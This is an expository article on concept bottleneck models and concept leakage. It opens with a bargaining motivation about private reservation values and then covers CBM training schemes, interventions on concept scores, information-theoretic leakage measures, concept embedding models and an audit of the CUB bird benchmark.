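# Concept bottleneck models, concept leakage and the reading of an agent's goals

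## Private values in bargaining and the concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first scores a list of concepts people have named, such as "the wing is black" or "the x-ray shows a bone spur", and then computes its output from those scores alone. A person can read the scores and change one by hand to see how the output changes. Researchers designed these models for tasks like grading x-rays and identifying birds, where the concepts describe what is in a picture. The same kind of layer can be built into an agent that pursues goals. In a negotiation, the other side would like to know those goals, and above all the worst deal the agent would accept. This section asks whether a concept layer could reveal them, starting with the economics and then turning to the machine learning.

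### Why hidden values destroy deals

In bargaining, private information is any relevant fact that only one side knows. The most important is usually a party's reservation value, the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. This is the highest price a buyer would pay or the lowest price a seller would take. If the buyer's reservation value is above the seller's, any price between the two leaves both better off than no agreement, but each knows only one end of that range.

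Suppose a seller owns an object that is worth nothing to her. The only buyer values it at either 60 or 100. The seller does not know which, but she puts the probability of 60 at 0.3 and of 100 at 0.7. She makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Only 60 and 100 are worth considering, because a price between them loses the low-value buyer just as 100 does but earns less from the high-value buyer, and a price below 60 earns less than 60 would. If she asks 60, she always sells and earns 60. If she asks 100, she sells with probability 0.7 and earns 70 on average, so she asks 100.

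In the other three cases out of ten, the buyer values the object at 60 but doesn't get it. Each failed sale loses 60 of value, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 60 = 18. If every sale went through, the average value would be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 100 = 88, but at the seller's best price it is only 70. Given what she knows, 100 is still the right price, as it is whenever the chance of a high-value buyer exceeds 60%.

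*Can Withholding or Damage Improve Welfare in Bilateral Trade Mechanisms?* (Manea and Maskin, 2020) starts with a closely related example, in which a seller places no value on a good and a buyer values it at 3 or 7 with equal probability. The seller does best by charging 7, so a buyer who values the good at 3 doesn't get it, even though he values it more than the seller does.

If the seller could see the buyer's value, she would charge each buyer exactly his value, 60 or 100, and no deal would fail. She would also keep the whole 88, so a buyer may not want her to see it. Asking him would not help, because a buyer with a value of 100 would answer "60" if that lowered the price. The seller knows this and ignores the answer, so a buyer whose value really is 60 cannot convince her.

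Political scientists know this problem from the study of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed that because fighting destroys lives and resources, two rational states always have some settlement that both prefer to war, provided that the stakes are divisible and neither state seeks risk. Fearon argued that war can still follow because the states have private information about their strength or resolve and reason to misrepresent it, or cannot commit to keeping a deal.

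Fearon's simplest illustration has two parties dividing $100, each with the option of paying $20 to fight for an even chance at all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than $30, and both do better with any split that gives each of them more. He then modelled a state that makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing the other state's cost of fighting. He found that under broad conditions its best demand carries some risk of war, much as the seller's best price carries some risk of no sale. He also let the other state announce beforehand what it would fight over. When that state lost nothing by making the announcement, the first state made the same demand whatever it heard, leaving aside cases where it picks its demand at random.

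Better bargaining rules cannot always solve this problem. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a buyer and a seller who each have a private value, drawn independently from continuous ranges that overlap. They proved that if both take part willingly and no outsider pays a subsidy, no procedure can bring about exactly those trades in which the buyer values the good more than the seller does. The proof covers all possible rules because one can recast any equilibrium of any bargaining game as a procedure in which both sides report their values honestly.

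The reason, as *Efficient Bilateral Trade* outlines it, is that each party must receive enough from the deal to make a truthful report worthwhile, and the gains from trade are too small to give both that much. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the best achievable procedure when both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It makes a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. It follows from their result that about 44% of the worthwhile trades fail. These are the trades with the least to gain, so only about 16% of the potential value is lost. A simple game reaches this optimum. Both sides name a price at the same moment and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium neither is honest, so a seller who values the object at 0 asks for a quarter, and a buyer who values it at 1 offers only three quarters.

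The theorem does not strictly cover the seller with two kinds of buyer, because it requires values to come from continuous ranges. Myerson and Satterthwaite themselves gave a case with two possible values on each side in which a fixed price produces every worthwhile trade, and a fixed price of 60 would do the same here. Deals fail in the 60/100 example because the seller sets the price and would rather gamble on a buyer who will pay 100. Still, both results depend on values being private, and the lost trades would be recovered if everyone knew the values.

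Economists still build on the 1983 theorem. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) takes it as the background for negotiations over several assets at once. Researchers have also begun to apply this kind of reasoning to software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts information asymmetries among seven risk factors for groups of AI agents, and lists bargaining as one of the settings where they do harm. An AI agent differs from a human buyer in that its owner, and perhaps the other side, can look at the numbers inside it. The concept bottleneck is an attempt to name some of these numbers, which have no names in an ordinary network.

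### The encoder, the head and the labels

The standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The idea of predicting named attributes first and the answer second goes back at least to work on faces and animals in 2009. The 2020 paper added a simple recipe for turning almost any modern network into a CBM, and studied what happens when a person edits the attributes. The field has grown quickly since. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than 100 works on CBMs, of which two date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

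A CBM has two parts. The encoder $g$ takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a numerical score for each of $k$ named concepts. The head $f$ takes those $k$ scores and returns the output, such as a species. The whole model computes $f(g(x))$. The concept layer is a bottleneck because the head receives only these scores, so the input can affect the output only through them.

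Each training example for such a model has three parts: an input $x$, the right answer $y$, and a list $c$ of labels, supplied by people, that record which concepts are true of that input. Koh and colleagues used two datasets. The first had 36,369 observations of knees, for which radiologists had graded ten features such as the narrowing of the joint space, and the task was to predict the severity of arthritis. The second had 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The crowdworkers who labelled the birds often disagreed, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow received that label. The trained model needs no concept labels, since its encoder produces the scores itself.

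For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder first produces a logit, which can be any number, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability between 0 and 1, called a soft score. A logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and a logit of 5 becomes 0.99. Rounding a soft score gives a hard score, which is 1 in both cases. A soft score therefore carries a degree that rounding removes. The head can use that degree even if it is unrelated to the concept's name, which is one way leakage can occur.

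### Three ways to train the two parts

Training adjusts the numbers inside $f$ and $g$ to make a measure of error, the loss, as small as possible. A CBM has two kinds of loss: $L_Y$ measures how far the output is from the right answer, and $L_{C_j}$ measures how far the score for concept $j$ is from its label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them, with $i$ running over the training examples.

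In independent training the two parts never meet. The encoder learns to predict the labels from the inputs, and the head learns to predict the answers from the true labels:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\,y^{(i)}\big).$$

As *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) explains, the head in this arrangement sees true concept values during training and estimated probabilities afterwards. This mismatch means that it learns from zeros and ones but later has to work with values such as 0.88.

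Sequential training removes the mismatch. The encoder learns exactly as before and then stays fixed, and the head learns from the encoder's scores in place of the true labels:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big).$$

The head can now adapt to the encoder's habits, including its mistakes. The encoder still has no stake in the final answer.

Joint training gives it one. Both parts learn together, on a weighted sum of the two losses:

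$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises the encoder for departing from the concept labels. When $\lambda$ is large, the encoder follows the labels closely and the result approaches sequential training. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, the labels stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary network with a middle layer of $k$ numbers. At intermediate values, the encoder can move a concept score away from its label if that helps the head predict correctly.

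Koh and colleagues measured the following errors on images held back from training. The knee figures are root mean square errors in the severity grade, on a four-level scale.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | Knee severity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | none to read | 0.441 |

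The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the knee task. It did on the bird task, but joint training recovered most of the loss. Koh and colleagues attribute this recovery to the joint model's freedom to modify the concepts to suit the task. That freedom helps with identifying species, but it gives anyone who wants to read the concepts a reason to examine them more closely, even though the joint model has the lowest concept error of the three models.

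One could also leave the ordinary network as it is and look for the concepts in it afterwards, by fitting a simple linear predictor (a probe) to its inner numbers. When the researchers tried this on birds, the probe got about 9% of the concepts wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. Even if a probe finds a pattern that goes along with "black wing", it doesn't provide a way to change that pattern alone and see what follows.

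### Overwriting a score

In a CBM that test is easy. An intervention means overwriting a concept score by hand and letting the head compute the output again.

Suppose a photograph shows a scarlet tanager, a red bird with black wings, in evening light that reddens the wing. The encoder gives "wing is red" a score of 0.8 and "wing is black" a score of 0.1 (all numbers here are illustrative). The head in the bird models is a single linear layer, so it scores each species by multiplying every concept score by a weight and adding the results. The scarlet tanager's weights are +3 on black wings and −2 on red wings. The summer tanager, which is red all over, has weights of −3 and +2, and all the other concepts fit the two species equally well. Wing colour then adds 3 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.3 to the scarlet tanager's total and +1.3 to the summer tanager's. Between these two species, the model wrongly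 gives the summer tanager a probability of about 93%.

A birdwatcher looks at the picture, sees that the wing is black, and sets "red" to 0 and "black" to 1. The two contributions become +3 and −3, and the model now gives the scarlet tanager a probability of more than 99%. She could make this correction without knowing the species, because she only had to recognise a black wing. Koh and colleagues likewise replaced all the scores for one property, such as wing colour, in a single step, since a person who looks at a wing sees its colour without considering each shade separately.

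Soft scores are harder to correct. The head in the researchers' sequential and joint bird models takes logits as input, and no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1. The researchers therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of the encoder's training outputs for "true" and the 5th percentile for "false". Corrections helped these models less than they helped the independent one. When the researchers connected a joint model's head to the probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

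On the knee task, correcting just two concepts cut the severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. One contrary result matters more than these successes for anyone who hopes to learn something from the scores. Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with a very small $\lambda$, so that the answers counted for much more than the concept labels. Replacing its scores with the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse, because the scores had drifted from the concepts they were named after and the head had learned to rely on the drifted scores.

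Even when an intervention works, it also shows only how the head responds to a changed number inside the network, not what would happen if the thing that number represents changed. Koh and colleagues carefully distinguish the two.

### Bits, policies and rewards

To say how much a score reveals about something other than its name, one needs a unit. Mutual information supplies it. Start with the uncertainty about some quantity $V$, its entropy, $H(V)=-\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$, which comes out in bits; the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between $V$ and a score $S$ is the amount by which seeing the score reduces that uncertainty on average:

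$$I(V;S)=H(V)-H(V\mid S).$$

It is zero if the score is independent of $V$, and it equals $H(V)$ if the score fully determines $V$. The seller's uncertainty about her buyer, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, is 0.88 bits, so she can learn at most that much about $V$ from any score.

However, a measurement can find information in a score that is of no use to the seller. Suppose first that she sees a signal that identifies the buyer's value correctly nine times in ten, whichever value he has. It carries 0.46 bits, about half of what there is to know. She would ask 60 after a "60" signal and 100 after a "100" signal, and the share of deals that fail would drop from 30% to 3%. Now suppose the signal is right only six times in ten. It still carries about 0.02 bits. But even after a "60" signal, the chance of a high-value buyer is 61%, just over the 60% above which asking 100 is more profitable.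 So she asks 100 whatever the signal, and just as many deals fail as before.

So far the buyer has been a person, but the buyer can also be an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. During training, the agent receives a number called the reward after each action, for example the value of the object minus the price paid. The policy is the rule by which the agent acts, and it gives a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ to each possible action $a$ in situation $s$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. After training, only the policy remains, and nothing in the method requires it to contain a number that represents what the agent was rewarded for.

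A policy can have a concept bottleneck like any other network. The encoder scores named concepts in the situation, the head turns the scores into an action, and the reward replaces the right answer in the formulas above. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trained such agents in a simulated kitchen, some jointly and some sequentially, and found that both groups reached about the same reward.

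Suppose the buyer is such an agent, and the seller can read its concept scores before she names her price. She might find "the object is undamaged" at 0.97 and "another seller is nearby" at 0.10. The scores are named, she can check them against the world, and with access to the agent she could overwrite them and watch what it does. But a buyer who values the object at 60 and a buyer who values it at 100 see the same undamaged object, so a readable concept layer may not tell the seller the buyer's value.

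## What concept leakage is and how it is measured

The scores may still carry the buyer's value, even though no concept is named for it. Suppose one agent buys objects for many owners, and each owner's value is part of its input. The head can't bid well without that value, but it receives only the concept scores. Joint training might then produce a score for "the object is undamaged" of 0.97 when the owner values the object at 100 and 0.91 when the owner values it at 60. Both scores round to 1, which is correct for an undamaged object. The difference between them is unrelated to damage, but the head can use it to set the bid.

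Leakage is information in a concept score that goes beyond the concept's true value and that the head can use. A seller who reads the scores might profit from this information if she knew how to decode it. But leakage also means that the scores' names don't fully describe what drives the bid. Researchers described the problem in 2021, after finding CBMs that predicted better than their concepts should have allowed.

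### One concept that did the work of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the same knee x-rays as Koh and colleagues to train separate models, each with only one of the ten graded features in its concept layer. A single feature is a poor guide to the overall severity of arthritis, so these models should have been much less accurate than a model with all ten.

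For comparison, the researchers also measured how well a head could predict severity from the true grade of that one feature. A score that carries information only about its feature can't predict severity better than the true grade does. The errors below use the same measure as Koh and colleagues' knee figures.

| Model | Lowest error with one concept | Highest error with one concept | Error with all ten |
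|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True grades | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model's score for the tenth feature was almost enough to predict severity without the other nine concepts. Predictions from that score alone had an error of 0.44, compared with 0.80 for predictions from the feature's true grade. The score must therefore have carried information about severity that the feature does not contain. Joint training encourages this because it also trains the encoder to reduce the error in predicting severity.

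The sequential models also did slightly better than the true grades on nine of the ten features. Margeloiu and colleagues treated the two as similar and concluded that independent training might be the only safe method. But the small advantage is odd because a sequential encoder never sees the severity grade during training. Later work showed that sequential models leak too.

The same researchers used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a given score. In bird photographs, the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the score for "leg colour" did not depend on the leg. This happened in both the joint and the independent models, even on pictures where the models predicted the concept correctly.

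The saliency maps are weaker evidence of leakage than the one-concept test, because an encoder that responds to the whole bird may still produce a score that matches the wing pattern exactly and carries no other information. The researchers also suspected that existing saliency methods did not suit CBMs well.

### Why soft scores leak without being trained to

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage in a case where the concepts should have been useless. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The only two concepts were "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, and a head given only the correct concept values could do no better than chance.

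*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model was right about 69% of the time. It was trained sequentially, so the encoder had learned nothing about odd and even numbers. The head needs at least 0.1 bits of information about the answer to be right that often on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. All of that information was leakage, because the true concepts never varied and so carried none.

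This may happen because the encoder gives a slightly higher "4" score to some digits than to others. A 9, for example, may score higher than a 0 because it looks more like a 4. Both scores are correctly close to zero, but the head can learn that higher scores tend to go with odd numbers.

Lockhart and colleagues explained this geometrically, using four clusters of points in a plane at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters. The right answers for the clusters, from lowest to highest, are no, yes, no and yes. Half the points in each concept group have the answer "yes", so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the answer.

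To detect the concept, the encoder only needs a number that rises with height. If it uses the height itself as the logit, the sigmoid turns the four heights into scores of about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. All four round correctly, but they also keep the clusters in order, so a head that receives the scores can distinguish the clusters. In the researchers' test, a head was right 86% of the time when given soft scores and 50% of the time when given hard ones. They also repeated the odd-and-even test with the digits 3 and 4, and rounding reduced accuracy from 67% to 51%.

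From these results, Lockhart and colleagues concluded that leakage comes solely from soft scores and that rounding prevents it completely. Mahinpei and colleagues, however, had concluded that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the scores take. The two findings are easier to reconcile if one considers how often the hard score is wrong. A hard score that always matches its concept carries no extra information, but one that is sometimes wrong can do so if its mistakes follow a pattern that helps to predict the answer.

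Mahinpei and colleagues also saw a use for leakage. If soft scores predict the answer much better than hard ones, the list of concepts may be wrong for the task, which is a reason to look for better ones. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) goes further and, as its title suggests, defends leakage itself.

### Sufficient scores that are not minimal

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, traced the problem to what training asks of a score. They used two terms from information theory. A score $S_j$ is sufficient for its concept $C_j$ if it contains everything there is to know about that concept. It is minimal if, once the concept is known, the score reveals nothing more about the input $X$:

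$$I(S_j;C_j)=H(C_j)\quad\text{(sufficient)},\qquad I(S_j;X\mid C_j)=0\quad\text{(minimal)}.$$

The second expression is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much the score reveals about the input to someone who already knows the concept's true value.

The concept loss in a CBM pushes each score towards being sufficient, meaning that the label can be recovered from it, but no term in the loss pushes the score towards being minimal. Almudévar and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a single score could encode the whole input and still satisfy the training objective. They use "nuisances" to mean everything in the input that isn't on the list of concepts.

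The usual concept loss discourages leakage slightly. For a true concept, a score of 0.91 gives a loss of about 0.094, while a score of 0.97 gives a loss of about 0.030. This difference is small, and in joint training a better prediction of the answer can easily outweigh it. Almudévar and colleagues instead propose an explicit penalty on the surplus information.

Their diagnosis also explains why soft scores are hard to correct. A leaky model can assign many different scores to an absent concept. The percentiles that Koh and colleagues substituted do not restore the extra information in the original score, and nothing in the model defines the right replacement.

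### A small example

Suppose a task has two yes-or-no concepts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, which are independent and each present half the time. The right answer $y$ is "yes" if at least one of them is present. An encoder gives the following scores for $c_1$.

| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Right answer $y$ | Score for $c_1$ | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
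| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The rounded score matches $c_1$ in every row, so its accuracy is perfect. But in the second row, the other concept raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4, which checking only accuracy would miss.

The answer is "yes" in three of the four equally likely cases, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If $c_1$ is present, the answer is certain. If $c_1$ is absent, the answer depends on $c_2$ and is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Knowing $c_1$ therefore leaves an average of 0.50 bits of uncertainty, so $c_1$ carries 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits about the answer. The score determines the answer in every row, because 0.1 means "no" and anything higher means "yes", so it carries the full 0.81 bits, 0.50 more than $c_1$.

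The score also contains information about $c_2$. When the score is 0.9, which happens half the time, $c_2$ could have either value. When it is 0.1 or 0.4, it determines $c_2$. On average, the score provides 0.5 bits of information about $c_2$, whereas $c_1$ itself provides none because the two concepts are independent.

Suppose the head has learned to use only this score and to answer "yes" whenever it is above 0.25. This rule always gives the right answer. A person then examines an input from the second row, finds that $c_1$ is absent, and changes the score from 0.4 to 0. The correction is accurate, but the head now wrongly answers "no", because the change removed the only information about $c_2$ that the head was using.

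Hard scores can also leak in this task. An encoder could output 1 for $c_1$ whenever either concept is present. That score would again carry 0.81 bits about the answer, but it would be wrong about $c_1$ in the second row, which occurs a quarter of the time. An ordinary check of concept accuracy would detect this leak but miss the soft version.

### Two kinds of leakage

The example contains both of the kinds that Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is extra information about the answer. Interconcept leakage (ICL) is extra information that scores carry about each other. With $k$ concepts, and before any scaling, one can write the two measures as

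$$\mathrm{CTL}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\big[I(S_j;Y)-I(C_j;Y)\big],$$

$$\mathrm{ICL}=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big[I(S_i;S_j)-I(C_i;C_j)\big].$$

The first measures how much more each score reveals about the answer than the true concept does, averaged over the concepts. The second measures how much more two scores reveal about each other than the two true concepts do, averaged over all pairs. The comparison with the true concepts matters because real concepts often occur together. If most birds with black wings also have black tails, accurate scores for the two should be related, and only a closer relation than the true one counts as leakage.

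In the example, suppose the score for $c_2$ is exactly right, so that it equals 0 or 1. The leakage into the answer is then 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.5 bits for the first score and 0 bits for the second, for an average of 0.25 bits. The only pair of scores shares 0.5 bits, while the true concepts share none, so the interconcept leakage is 0.5 bits.

Values in bits are hard to compare between tasks because identifying which of 200 species a bird belongs to takes more information than answering a yes-or-no question. Dividing the first measure by the entropy of the answer puts it on a common scale. In this example, $c_1$ removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer, and its leaky score removes 100%.

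To detect leakage, one has to ask whether the first score reveals more about $c_2$ than $c_1$ does, where $c_1$ is the concept that the score is supposed to represent. One can't use $c_2$ as the baseline, because nothing reveals more about a concept than the concept itself.

Checking whether the scores are correlated would be simpler, but correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so two scores can be uncorrelated while one still helps to predict the other. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which trains the parts of the concept layer to be uncorrelated, and found that each part could still encode several concepts.

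Neither measure is enough by itself. Suppose the score labelled $c_1$ equals $c_2$. It carries 0.31 bits about the answer, as much as $c_1$ would, so the concepts-task leakage is zero even though the score represents the wrong concept. The interconcept measure detects the mistake because the two scores are identical and share one bit of information. More generally, errors in a score reduce its information about the answer, while leakage increases it, so the two can cancel out in the concepts-task measure.

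Parisini and colleagues report that their two measures strongly predict how a model behaves under intervention and outperform existing alternatives. If this result holds widely, an auditor could compute the measures from data with labelled concepts and answers to learn whether corrections are likely to help, before anyone spends time correcting the model's concepts by hand.

### A competing measure, and how to estimate it

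Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage with a single quantity for the whole concept layer. Write $S$ for all the scores together and $C$ for all the true concepts. Their measure is

$$I(Y;S\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid S,C).$$

This is how much the scores reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the true value of every concept on the list.

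This measure gives zero for the task with two concepts, because the true values of $c_1$ and $c_2$ determine the answer and the scores can add nothing. If the list had contained only $c_1$, the same score would have had a leakage of 0.5 bits. The measure detects information from outside the list, but not information that has moved from one listed concept to another. Both kinds of leakage matter to a person who wants to correct one score at a time.

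The minimality condition of Almudévar and colleagues is stricter than either of the other approaches. A score that also varied with the photograph's brightness would fail the condition, even if brightness were unrelated to the answer. Such a score would add nothing to concepts-task leakage, but if two scores both varied with brightness, they would share more information than they should, and the interconcept measure would rise.

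Real models have many soft scores, so nobody can read the probabilities off a table as in the example. Makonnen and colleagues estimate their measure by training two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true concepts and the scores together. Each classifier's average log loss estimates the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and the difference between the two losses is the estimated leakage. The researchers also adjust the classifiers' probabilities so that their confidence matches how often they are right, since overconfidence would distort the estimate.

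They tested this on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. Some input features determined the true concepts, and others went into the scores and the answer without affecting the concepts. As they moved features from the second group to the first, the true leakage fell, and so did the estimate in nearly all settings. The most reliable classifier was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

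Some of the leakage estimates were negative, although the true amount of information can't be. The researchers attributed this to noise and the limits of their implementation. An imperfect classifier overstates the remaining uncertainty, so if the classifier with more inputs is less well trained than the other, it can have the higher loss, which makes the estimated leakage negative. A small estimate may therefore mean that the scores carry little extra information, or that the classifier failed to detect it.

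The main tests also used constructed scores, not scores from a trained encoder. The researchers tried the measure on jointly trained CBMs while varying $\lambda$, and it behaved as they expected, but they describe this result as preliminary.

### Concept embedding models

In 2022 Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced concept embedding models (CEMs), which give each concept a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of the single number used so far. The aim was to lose less accuracy than a CBM does by forcing everything through a few scores.

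For each concept $j$, a CEM computes two embeddings from the input, $\mathbf e_j^+$ for "present" and $\mathbf e_j^-$ for "absent". It also computes a probability $p_j$ that the concept is present. The head receives a mixture of the two:

$$\mathbf e_j=p_j\,\mathbf e_j^+ +(1-p_j)\,\mathbf e_j^-.$$

A person can read $p_j$ and set it to 0 or 1. But both embeddings depend on the input, so even after someone sets $p_j$, the head still receives information about the image that is not in the displayed scores. A route for such information is called a bypass.

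Parisini and colleagues regard concepts-task leakage as part of the design of CEMs, and also found interconcept leakage in them. Almudévar and colleagues say CEMs may be even less interpretable than ordinary CBMs, because their richer representations tend to leak more.

The benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) shows what the extra numbers can contain. It uses generated pictures of cartoon robots of two types, called Glorps and Drents. A known formula assigns the type from features such as head shape and whether the feet are pointed or flat. The feet come in ten styles, but the training pictures show only six. In one version of the task, the concept list names those six styles and has no concept for pointed feet in general. About 40% of the test robots have one of the other four styles, so all the foot concepts are false for them, and the prediction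 head can't determine from the correct concept values whether their feet are pointed.

The embeddings of a CEM did contain this missing fact. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet identified whether other robots of the same kind had pointed feet with about 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on familiar robots did much worse on the unfamiliar ones, with an accuracy between 30% and 90% in four training runs. The CEM's own head, which had also learned only from familiar robots, made little use of the information.

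Measures based on mutual information count everything that an ideal reader could extract from a score or an embedding. They may therefore greatly overstate leakage, which by definition concerns only what the head can use.

### When the measures miss the real route

Skirzyński and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare both of Parisini's measures directly with what models do under intervention. They computed the measures for four designs on the version of the task with six foot concepts: a standard CBM; a CEM; a probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a bell curve of possible values; and an energy-based CBM, which learns how well images, concepts and answers fit together.

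They also tested reliance on leakage by rounding each model's own concept predictions and feeding them back as if they were corrections. Rounding does not change which label the model predicts for each concept, so accuracy should not change if the head uses only the named concepts. The last column below gives the change in accuracy on the robots that received these false corrections.

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
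|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

The leakage figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. For the CEM and the probabilistic CBM, high leakage goes with a large loss of accuracy, as Parisini and colleagues would predict. The other two rows fit this pattern less well.

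The standard CBM has some leakage but loses nothing from it. Its head was trained on the true concept values, as in independent training, so it never learned to use any other information in the scores. The leakage measures use only the scores and the right answers, so they do not depend on how the head works.

The energy-based model has almost no measured leakage, yet it loses six points. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that this model predicts the type of robot directly from the image and switches to its concepts only when someone intervenes. Its concept scores can be free of leakage because the prediction doesn't depend on them until then. A low leakage score is reassuring only if one has first checked that the head receives nothing except the concept scores.

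The test with rounded predictions is useful because it does not depend on estimating information. In another version of the task, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, supplied the concept labels for training. Correcting the concepts with their true values then lowered the CBM's accuracy by 14.7 points on the robots concerned. Feeding back its own rounded predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Most of the drop therefore came from losing the extra information in the soft scores rather than from the new values themselves.

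## Where the extra information comes from in trained models

Experiments with cartoon robots and handwritten digits show that concept scores can leak, but they do not measure how much of an ordinary model's accuracy depends on leakage. Widely used concept models name the right species in more than 70% of the pictures in the field's standard benchmark, the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of that accuracy the named concepts can explain.

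They looked for two different failures. In one, information bypasses the displayed scores. In the other, the head uses only the scores, but the scores follow something other than what their names describe. For example, a score for "curved beak" might rise whenever a bird's general appearance suggests a curved-beaked species, even if the beak is hidden. Such a score is ungrounded, because it doesn't depend on the evidence a person would look for.

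If a model has a bypass, its concept scores can all be correct and still not explain the output. An ungrounded score contributes to the output, but its name doesn't accurately describe what it measures, so a person who corrects the score may also remove evidence that the head used.

### Two sets of labels for the same birds

The original bird data had per-image labels, with one crowdworker per photograph marking which attributes were present and how certain they were of each mark. Koh and colleagues turned these into class-level labels by taking a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a crow has the same labels, even when a branch hides the wings. A model that recognises a crow could therefore score 100% on concept accuracy by reproducing the 112 labels for crows, without examining any of the parts they describe.

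Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the marks that workers were surest about discarded almost half the pairs but raised agreement only to 84%, so uncertain marks are not the main cause of the disagreement. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept that is absent according to the class-level label. This can happen when males and females of a species look different, because the majority vote keeps only the more common plumage. In the rest, the worker did not mark a concept that is present according to the class-level label, often because the part was not visible.

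An encoder that reported exactly what the workers saw would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, while the concept models in the audit matched them about 95%. Some of the difference may come from workers' mistakes, since a more careful observer might agree with the labels more often. But no observer can see the colour of a hidden leg, so a model that gets it right must be relying on what is typical of the species.

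The researchers trained classifiers on the true per-image labels, without the photographs, to see how much information the visible concepts give about the species. The best one, a small neural network, identified the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. This is far below 70%, though the researchers don't treat it as a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a yes-or-no label omits shades of colour that a model could legitimately use.

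The choice of labels also affects the leakage measures. Class-level labels already determine the species, so when they are used as the true concepts, Makonnen and colleagues' measure is zero whatever the scores contain. The same scores could show substantial leakage if per-image labels were used instead.

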